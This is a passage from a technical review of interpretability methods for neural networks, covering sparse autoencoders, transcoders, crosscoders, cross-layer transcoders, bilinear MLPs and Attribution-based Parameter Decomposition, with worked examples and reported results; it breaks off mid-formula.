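To test completeness, the researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, it mostly duplicates existing latents. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller dictionary, after checking that this roughly predicts the effect on the error. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded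 to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger dictionary's. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features altogether.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Some of their latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if training had merged simple features instead of splitting a broad one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, two separate latents with activation 1 incur a penalty of 2λ, whereas a single "blue square" latent needs an activation of √2 and incurs a lower penalty of about 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce the combined latent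 even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 written directions of a first one. This *meta-autoencoder* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled latents that a small autoencoder finds directly.

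This is good evidence that the directions in large dictionaries aren't atomic, although the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. It's weaker evidence about the network, because describing Einstein's direction as a sum of simpler directions doesn't show that the network ever uses those simpler directions separately. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

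### Error and missing geometry

Larger dictionaries do reconstruct activations better, but with diminishing returns. For the GPT-2 autoencoders, the results were:

| Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

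The last column compares the model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction with its loss when the activations are set to zero. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, so even 98% recovery may be far from perfect. A stricter measure is how much training it would take to reach the same loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for an autoencoder with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, the model predicted text only as well as it had after about 10% of its training.

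A circuit of a few latents may explain a behaviour in the reconstructed model, but the original model may also rely on mechanisms in the part of its activations that the latents don't reconstruct. Transcoders don't remove this problem. Dunefsky and colleagues found them about as unfaithful to the original model as autoencoders.

A dictionary can also lose information about how its latents relate. Leask and colleagues describe earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week formed a cycle. A list of these latents omits the cycle, which the network might use to work out which day comes next. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions the assumption behind such lists that single directions with specific functions are enough to break down any mechanism.

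One response is to give each unit more than one dimension. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaces linear latents with quadratic ones and finds that multidimensional structures are common in language models. The subspace these autoencoders recover is stable, but the individual units within it differ from one autoencoder to another. The subspace may therefore be a more reliable finding than the particular directions used to divide it.

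### Features of the activations or of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that these problems have a common source. A method that examines one layer's activations in isolation tends to find *features of the activations*, which describe the activations compactly. Understanding the network requires *features of the model*, which make its computation simple to describe. The two can differ because activations contain structure that later layers don't use, and because the activations don't show which of several possible descriptions later layers use.

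Their simplest example is a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. If all the data lie on a complicated curve, the activations will trace that curve or a transformed version of it. A researcher could describe the curve in detail without learning anything about the network, because the network does not use the curve.

The network might use a curve but divide it differently than an autoencoder does. An autoencoder with 500 latents could cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 short segments. Later layers might use 100 directions, with coarse resolution along most of the curve and fine resolution in a few places that matter for the task. The activations alone don't show which places matter. Similarly, they don't show whether "blue square" is one feature or two, because that depends on what later layers read.

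Chughtai and Bushnaq's last example concerns by-products of computation. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the output weights combine their activations into one number. The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations. Training an autoencoder on these activations doesn't favor that direction, because only the output weights distinguish it from the others. With a single function, one could look at those weights. In a larger network, 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. An autoencoder could then find many directions that each seem to relate to some task but aren't the ones later layers use.

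One of several objections from readers on the forum LessWrong was that researchers can test a latent by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. This would expose a feature that the network doesn't use at all. The reply was that such a test gives some evidence but can't distinguish the network's feature from a nearby direction, and that it's unclear what effect changing a feature should ideally have.

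Another reader argued that dividing the right concepts differently is still useful. If "red square" and "red circle" cover everything red, their combined effects show what red does, and a person can read both labels. The post's defenders replied that the same argument would justify using neurons, since neurons describe the activations with no reconstruction error and every feature is some combination of them. A decomposition is supposed to identify which combinations later layers use.

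This response is convincing if the aim is to recover mechanisms, but less so if it is to find which concepts a network represents. Neurons and "red square" latents may both divide the computation incorrectly, but only the latents have labels that a person can use.

Other readers doubted that weights would be enough either. Someone with a full account of a classifier's weights still couldn't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it classifies, which they would have to learn from the data. This suggests that any method will need inputs at some point to give its units a meaning, though it doesn't justify studying activations in isolation.

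One reader who tried the x² example noted that the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations points along the output weights, so a method that also used gradients could find the right direction. This supports the original argument, because gradients carry information about what happens downstream. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest using gradients, several layers at once, or the weights. They consider transcoders an improvement but agree that ordinary ones can still pick up structure in the data that the network doesn't use, and can merge colour with shape.

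They also accept that the argument isn't decisive, which is why the title includes "may". Their examples show that a single-layer method can go wrong, but not how often it does in a trained language model. The blind study of citations suggests that at least some latents are close to something the network computes.

### A substitute with a different form

Even a transcoder that matched the MLP's output would not fully explain how the MLP computes it. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the transcoder's functions have a different form from the original layer's, which makes it hard to relate its latents to the parameters that do the computing. Editing a transcoder latent can change what the network does, but it doesn't show which of the original weights to change.

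It also makes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs harder to predict. Suppose a researcher trains a transcoder for the absolute-value network using only positive inputs. A single latent, ReLU(x), matches every training example exactly, but for the input −3 it returns 0 instead of 3. So low error on familiar data doesn't show that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the layer. A broader dataset would fix this case, but nobody can check every kind of input to a language model.

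### Reading the weights between units

A transcoder's virtual weights can help describe a network without going through its inputs one at a time, but they don't reliably show which latents affect each other. A large d_i · e_j suggests that latent i matters to latent j, yet in a crowded space even unrelated units have nonzero dot products. In the two-dimensional example with three features, a unit that writes d₁ has a virtual weight of −½ to any later unit that reads d₂, whether or not the two are related.

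Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define an *interference weight* as a linear connection between interpretable parts through the residual stream that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find such weights, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out the rescaling step that most transformers have, so that paths through the stream would be exact products of matrices.

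They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, latents and output scores, including those that pass through attention heads. The expanded model had 331 million virtual weights. Adding the transcoder's error back at each token made its output identical to the original model's.

For each virtual weight, they measured two things. *Effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. For a weight w that leads to the score of a single token j, it is

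effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the unit it comes from, p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the data. If a weight adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.5, this formula gives 0.5. If it adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, the result is about 0.0002. So a large weight can be ineffective if other paths have already made its target very unlikely.

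*Helpfulness* is the average change in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The weight was helping if the loss goes up and harmful if it goes down. This measure is closer to what a researcher wants to know, but it takes a lot of compute for most kinds of connection, so Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every weight and helpfulness mostly for samples of weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place. Both ends of this connection are ordinary tokens, so a poor dictionary can't be the cause of the misleading weight.

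A weight's size is a useful guide for some latents but not for others. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful, but for one that responds mainly to the ends of French words, they lead to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Effectiveness separates helpful weights from harmful ones better than size does, though not completely.

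Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a network sparse enough to interpret. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, damaged performance considerably.

Judging by helpfulness, a better filter probably wouldn't solve the problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Only 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total help, but 2.4% of all 331 million weights would be about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

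The researchers conclude that the units are a bigger obstacle than the filter. For example, a description that grouped tokens by language or part of speech might need far fewer connections. They acknowledge that some of the transcoder's latents respond to unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too. The experiment covers only one very small model, so it doesn't show how dense the connections would be in a larger one. Removing a virtual weight also doesn't correspond to an edit of the original model, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other virtual weights share.

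### MLPs whose weights can be read exactly

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the need for a substitute by changing the network itself. A *bilinear MLP* computes

output = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the stream. Many current language models use a similar layer but pass one of the readings through a nonlinear function first, and that function is what makes the weights hard to analyse.

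Without it, the output along any chosen direction u is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. A symmetric matrix Q holds the strength of each pair, and linear algebra splits Q into perpendicular directions v_i, its *eigenvectors*, each with a weight λ_i, its *eigenvalue*:

u · output = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

This is exact for every input. Suppose the output is the product x₁x₂, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is a logical AND. The decomposition is

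x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

On the input (1, 1) the terms are 1 and 0, so the result is 1. On (1, 0) they are ¼ and ¼, so they cancel. One neuron could compute this product directly, or two could each compute one of the squares. Q is the same in both cases, so the decomposition doesn't depend on how training divided the computation among neurons.

In image classifiers, the method gave readable results from the weights alone. For handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and they were similar across training runs. Keeping only a few of them hardly changed the accuracy. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, made the classifier mistake it for a particular digit. They constructed these patterns without running the network, so they could use the eigenvectors to predict its behaviour.

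In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, the researchers found a circuit that reverses sentiment. After a word such as "not", a latent raises the scores of positive words if the context would otherwise favour negative ones. Its strongest inputs combine much like the AND example, because both a negation and negative sentiment must be present. Two eigenvectors captured most of the pattern, and their combined activation had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most latents in three models, measured on inputs where the latent was active.

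In a shallow network, the output direction u can be the direction of a particular answer, but in a deeper one Pearce and colleagues take it from a sparse autoencoder, so the choice of units again depends on a dataset and a dictionary. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to one another, and features in superposition aren't. The decomposition of the layer is exact, but its pieces may not each have a single meaning.

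Bilinear models appear to perform nearly as well as standard ones. Pearce and colleagues found that they reached the same loss for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to transformers whose attention is also bilinear, citing several studies in which such models performed about as well as ordinary ones. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use the nonlinear version, which has no equivalent exact form. A developer who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

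## Activation units that cross layers and heads

Most sparse dictionaries cover only one layer. If a network carries one feature through ten layers, ten autoencoders will each learn a separate copy of it. If two layers compute a feature together, the dictionary for either layer will capture only part of the computation. Training one dictionary per layer therefore assumes that the boundaries between layers are good places to divide the network.

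The structure of a transformer gives some reason to doubt this. All layers share the residual stream, so layer 6 may not use what layer 5 added. The two layers then work in parallel, much like two halves of one wide MLP. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *cross-layer superposition* for cases where such layers represent features jointly.

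### One latent for several layers

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to follow features through a network by training one dictionary on token vectors from different layers. The same latent could then activate at any layer. This method can follow a feature as long as the feature keeps the same direction from layer to layer.

A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, drops that condition. Each latent has a separate direction in every layer but only one activation:

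f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l x^l + b_enc)

x̂^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

Here x^l is the stream at layer l. The encoder adds up readings from every layer, and the decoder reconstructs every layer from the same list f. Training minimizes

loss = Σ_l ‖x^l − x̂^l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖

where d_i^l is the direction that latent i writes at layer l. The penalty counts each layer that a latent writes to separately.

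Suppose the feature "this text is in French" persists through four layers with strength 1, along directions d¹, d², d³ and d⁴ of length 1. Four per-layer autoencoders need four latents to represent it, and a circuit diagram needs three arrows to show that the feature carries over from each layer to the next. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent whose encoder weights at each layer l are ¼d^l and whose decoder weights are d^l. The four layers' contributions add up to an activation of 1, and the decoder reconstructs all four vectors exactly.

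The crosscoder uses fewer latents here, but the penalty is 4λ either way. Lindsey and colleagues chose a formula that makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders. They could instead have joined the four directions into one long vector and used its length, √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The penalty would be only 2λ, and training would favour the merged latent.

A crosscoder for an 18-layer model reached a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, though at large budgets it took about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. It also described the activity of the whole model with far fewer active latents. Most latents wrote most strongly at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, which is a problem for any method that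 relies on a fixed direction. These results don't prove that layers compute features jointly, since one layer could produce a feature and the next could simply amplify it.

A latent may write to many layers but depend on very few. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models. They set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured how much each latent's activation changed, then divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. The result is 8 if all the layers matter equally and 1 if only one matters. The average was about 2, while the same calculation on the lengths of the directions that each latent writes to the layers gave more than 7. Latents that depended on few layers tended to detect surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on more layers detected concepts such as US states.

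Demou and colleagues then hid random layers during training and made the latents share a small set of layer patterns. These changes roughly doubled the average dependence and cut the reconstruction error by 25 to 50%. They regard the original result as a failure of crosscoders. That result weakens the case that crosscoder latents capture joint computation, but it is less of a problem for persistent features, which only need to be read once.

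### Cross-layer transcoders

A *cross-layer transcoder* reads each feature once by design. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained them on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} a^k

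JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The target for ŷ^l is y^l, the real output of the MLP at layer l. The loss is

loss = Σ_l ‖y^l − ŷ^l‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

where i runs over the latents of all layers, c is a constant, and d_i joins all the directions that latent i writes into one long vector. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an active latent never costs more than λ, however many layers it writes to.

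| Dictionary | Reads | Reconstructs | Penalty for an active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder at one layer | That layer's stream | The same stream | Activation × length of its direction |
| Crosscoder | The stream at all layers | The stream at all layers | Activation × sum of its directions' lengths |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | MLP outputs there and later | tanh of c × activation × length of its joined directions |

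Transcoders model only what the MLPs add to the residual stream, so they need no latents for a feature that stays there unchanged. But in many models the stream vector grows from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues argue that a model must keep amplifying a feature to keep it large relative to newer information. Per-layer transcoders learn a separate latent for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" they produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer. In a pair of example graphs, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer latents and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

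When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents did worse. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Because the replacement is far from a perfect copy, the researchers study each prompt by freezing the attention patterns and adding the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. The activations and outputs on that prompt then match the original's exactly, although the mechanisms might differ.

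### Shorter circuits and skipped steps

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a possible difference in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so it is less faithful if the original model does work this way.

To test their graphs, they ablated latents on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the models diverged over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly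 similar scores for direction. On these averages, crossing layers doesn't seem to make a replacement less faithful overall, though an average could easily hide a missing step.

A cross-layer latent is also awkward to edit. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output partly causes layer 3's, so adding the latent's directions at both layers counts some of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by holding the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer and letting the model run normally afterwards, but this method makes it hard to measure the latent's whole effect.

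Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, looked for missing steps in a network they had built by hand, so they knew its algorithm. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

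i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), e and h are 1 while f and g are 0, so i = 1. If only one pair differs, e, f, g and h add up to 1, so i = 0.

Both kinds of transcoder reconstructed all 16 possible inputs perfectly. The per-layer version learned second-layer latents that read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer version used no second-layer latents. Instead, four first-layer latents wrote i directly, each activating on a different one of the four inputs whose answer is 1. This in effect replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer makes the real network return i = 0 for every input, but the cross-layer circuit implies that i wouldn't change.

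The penalty helps explain this. A latent that writes a direction of length 1 to each of N layers has a joined length of √N, whereas N separate latents have a total length of N. The tanh makes the difference larger. With c = 1, the French feature from the earlier example would have a penalty of 0.96λ as one latent and 3.05λ as four. The lower penalty is useful when the four latents would be copies of one another, but it also applies when they would be four different steps.

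One reader of the post argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoders on values other than 1 and −1. The reply welcomed the test but said that two circuits could give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. The blocked-connection example supports this reply, because the intervention affects the two circuits differently even on familiar inputs.

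In real language models the evidence is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small in matching ways. The cross-layer one often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer ones had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer latents' positive contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the per-layer latents' contribution accumulated steadily with depth. But the Gemma transcoders came from two separate projects, so differences in training might account for some of the difference in Gemma.

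The per-layer and cross-layer graphs explained one prompt quite differently. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains a list of verbs that ends in "sell". The per-layer graph for Gemma included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped to predict "sell". These latents were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering them negatively made the model predict "selling" instead. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorization. They concede that the cross-layer graph could be the correct one, because nobody knows the true circuit. Still, the steering result suggests that Gemma relies at least partly on a general feature that the cross-layer graph leaves out.

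Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a milder version of the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Their transcoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers for each token. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents on average, although its output is fairly easy to reconstruct. The last layer received 0.9 and relied on latents from earlier layers. But most of the layers from 10 to 22, whose outputs are harder to reconstruct, also received 12 to 14 each, so the computation was not concentrated in the first layers.

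Compared with a fixed 10 latents per layer, this reduced the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1%. Zhuo and colleagues also report more complete circuits, in which latents carry more of the influence on the output and error terms carry less, but a lookup table that skipped every intermediate step could also score well on that measure. Output accuracy isn't much help either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two kinds of transcoder as substitutes for the MLPs of an image model and found very similar accuracy.

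Lange and colleagues propose adding up the lengths of a latent's directions, as the 2024 crosscoder did, so that the penalty for writing to N layers grows with N rather than √N. A reader who experimented a little with this on Qwen 3 saw hardly any change in how the active latents were distributed, which suggests that the square root isn't the whole cause. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, but this might lose much of the benefit of writing across layers. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted crosscoder latents to a window of layers, the loss changed fairly steadily with the size of the window, so no particular size captured most of the benefit.

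### Computations shared between heads

Cross-layer circuits, like per-layer ones, take the attention patterns as given, and Ameisen and colleagues show how much this can leave out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. Their graph traces the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

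Explaining attention one head at a time may not fill this gap, because several heads may share a computation. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan called this possibility *attention head superposition* in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head can't follow both rules by attending to the 0, because the information it copies depends only on the token it attends to and would be the same in both cases. When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

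Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah partly withdrew this interpretation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. They had found that two heads are enough for a large number of such rules. The first looks at the current token and predicts 4 after every 1 and 5 after every 2. The second looks for a 0. If it finds one, it adds nothing, and if not, it looks at the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. They were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word, because the heads implement a simple condition instead of squeezing in more features than there is room for. (In practice, trained models divided the rules between the heads less neatly.)

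Neither head computes the rule alone, which matters more for choosing units than the name does. Someone who studied only the first head would conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes another two-head model in which the information a head copies from one token depends on other tokens it isn't attending to.

These are all toy models, and it is less clear how often heads in large language models share work in this way. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team made attention superposition a priority and tried several approaches. In the meantime, individual heads remain a practical unit, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting them one at a time.

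### A basis chosen by its effect on the next layer

Crosscoders and transcoders learn their units by reconstructing activations. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq and colleagues instead choose directions by their effect on the next layer. They measure this effect with the *Jacobian*, a matrix of how much each coordinate of the next layer changes when each coordinate of the current layer changes slightly.

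Suppose the current layer has coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the next layer computes

y₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

In these coordinates, x₁ and x₂ each affect both outputs, giving four connections. If we instead use the Jacobian's *singular vectors* (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, the first affects only y₁, with strength 2.83, and the second affects only y₂, with strength 1.41. This leaves two connections, and we can rank the directions by importance using these strengths. The third coordinate affects nothing, so the method drops it. In a real network the Jacobian changes from input to input, so a single set of directions can't separate the connections this cleanly for every input.

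*The Local Interaction Basis* addresses the objection that a dictionary may describe structure in the activations that later layers never use. On a network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and on a small image classifier, its method isolated the features that matter for later computation, and the researchers could interpret some of them from their connections. The method did not work well on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and one trained on children's stories. Its features there sometimes had sparser connections than those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance, but the connections were still fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

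Superposition may be part of the reason, since a basis can't contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. The method also finds a separate basis for each layer, so a feature that persists through four layers would still appear four times.

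## Parameter components and the first method for finding them

A network's parameter vector already includes the weights of every layer, so a part of it can span several layers. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, builds on this by writing a network's weights as a sum of *parameter components*. Each component has one entry for every weight in the network, so it is a network of the same shape.

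The absolute-value network from the beginning, with weights (1, −1, 1, 1), splits into two components:

(1, −1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, −1, 0, 1)

The first component computes ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(−x), so no input needs both. Each component contains one weight from before the ReLU and one from after it.

### The case for parameter space

Braun and colleagues argue that parameter space can represent any mechanism a network might use. The full parameter vector implements everything the network does and the zero vector implements nothing, so individual mechanisms should lie somewhere in between. A component can combine weights from any set of neurons, attention heads and layers. A crosscoder's latents can also span layers, but they describe the activations that result from a computation, so one would still have to work out which weights produced them.

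A component can also act in several dimensions at once. If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, it could compute "three days later" by rotating the circle, which takes a single rank-two matrix. A dictionary with one latent per day would need seven rules to describe the same step.

Superposition is also less of an obstacle for parameter components. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 50 neurons has 50 dimensions of neuron activations, but its input matrix contains 50,000 weights. Two components can use all the same neurons and still be perpendicular vectors in that larger space. Braun and colleagues expect a network to have fewer mechanisms than weights, so components don't have to outnumber the dimensions of their space, whereas latents usually outnumber the dimensions of activation space.

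Their most distinctive argument concerns feature splitting in larger dictionaries. Suppose a layer passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged, and the vector carries the three features from the earlier autoencoder example, along directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, 120 degrees apart. A transcoder could use one latent per feature, and with more latents it could split each feature by strength or context, even though the layer does only one thing.

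Parameter components have to add up to the layer's actual matrix, which here is the identity matrix I. It is possible to write I as three rank-one pieces, one per feature:

I = ⅔ d₁d₁ᵀ + ⅔ d₂d₂ᵀ + ⅔ d₃d₃ᵀ

But if the input is d₁, the first piece returns only ⅔ d₁, and the other two supply the remaining ⅓ d₁. Every input needs all three pieces, so the split saves nothing, and a single two-dimensional component is the better description. The requirement that components sum to the weights limits splitting.

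All of this depends on what Braun and colleagues call the *assumption of parameter linearity*. It says that mechanisms add up to the network's weights, and that the output stays nearly the same when any combination of the mechanisms an input doesn't need is partly or wholly removed. Theoretical constructions of networks that compute in superposition approximately satisfy this assumption. Whether large trained networks do has to be tested, and Braun and colleagues tested only toy models.

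### Earlier ways of splitting weights

Researchers broke up weight matrices long before APD. *Singular value decomposition* writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices whose reading directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their writing directions. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the method has revealed interpretable structure in trained networks, but it cannot give more parts than the matrix's rank. It also treats one matrix at a time, so it cannot find a mechanism that spans layers.

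*Non-negative matrix factorization* approximates a matrix as a product of two matrices without negative entries, so its parts cannot cancel each other out. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, sometimes after multiplying the weights of neighbouring layers together. Braun and colleagues say it has the same upper limit on the number of parts. Both methods use only the matrix, so neither favours parts that some inputs don't need.

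A third approach attaches a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1, to each weight or neuron, and trains the masks to keep only what a task needs. One set of masks can cover the whole network, so layers are no barrier. However, the researcher has to choose the task and collect data for it. Masks also favour the network's own coordinates. The identity matrix shows why:

(1, 0; 0, 1) = (½, ½; ½, ½) + (½, −½; −½, ½)

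(A semicolon marks a new row.) The first piece reads and writes the direction (1, 1), and the second reads and writes (1, −1). If a network used these two directions on different inputs, this would be the right way to divide the matrix. A mask only multiplies the existing weights, so it can't turn a 0 into the ½ that this division needs. Parameter components allow the division because their entries can cancel when added together.

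In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan found this freedom odd because it allows a mechanism to consist of three times one weight minus two times another. Sharkey, one of APD's inventors, replied that researchers have to find the basis and can't presume it. If training has made the neurons' axes special, he expects APD to recover them, although no term in its objective pushes towards them.

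### How the method works

APD starts with a fixed number of random components and trains them to meet three requirements. The components should add up to the network's weights (*parameter faithfulness*), each input should need as few of them as possible (*minimality*), and each should use as little machinery as possible (*simplicity*). Parameter faithfulness is stricter than circuit faithfulness, which concerns only behaviour.

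Any two of these requirements would be easy to satisfy without the third. A single component equal to the whole network is faithful, and only one component is used for each input, but it isn't simple. Making every weight a separate component is faithful and simple, but processing one input may take thousands of components. And if the components didn't have to match the network's weights, they could be small networks that produce the right outputs in a way unrelated to how the original network does it.

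Each training step begins by running the original network on an input x and computing the gradient of every output with respect to every weight. APD uses these gradients to give each component an *attribution*, an estimate of how much the output depends on it:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_c,i )² ]

Here θ_i is the network's i-th weight, P_c,i is the corresponding entry of component c, f_o is output number o, and d is the number of outputs. For the absolute-value network on the input 3, the gradient is (3, 0, 3, 0). The component (1, 0, 1, 0) therefore gets an attribution of 6, and the component (0, −1, 0, 1) gets 0.

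The gradient-based ranking is correct, but the estimated effect of removing the first component is too large, because removing it lowers the output by 3, not 6. Gradients measure the effect of a small change, and extending that to a large change assumes the effect grows in proportion. In this network, shrinking the component shrinks two weights that multiply each other, so the effect isn't proportional.

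APD then keeps the k components with the highest attributions, adds them up, and runs the network again with only those weights. Training adjusts the components to make the second output match the first. (In practice, APD picks the highest attributions across a whole batch of inputs, so k is an average and some inputs get more components than others.)

The three losses are

L_faithfulness = Σ_i (θ_i − Σ_c P_c,i)²

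L_minimality = D( f(x; θ), f(x; Σ_c s_c(x) P_c) )

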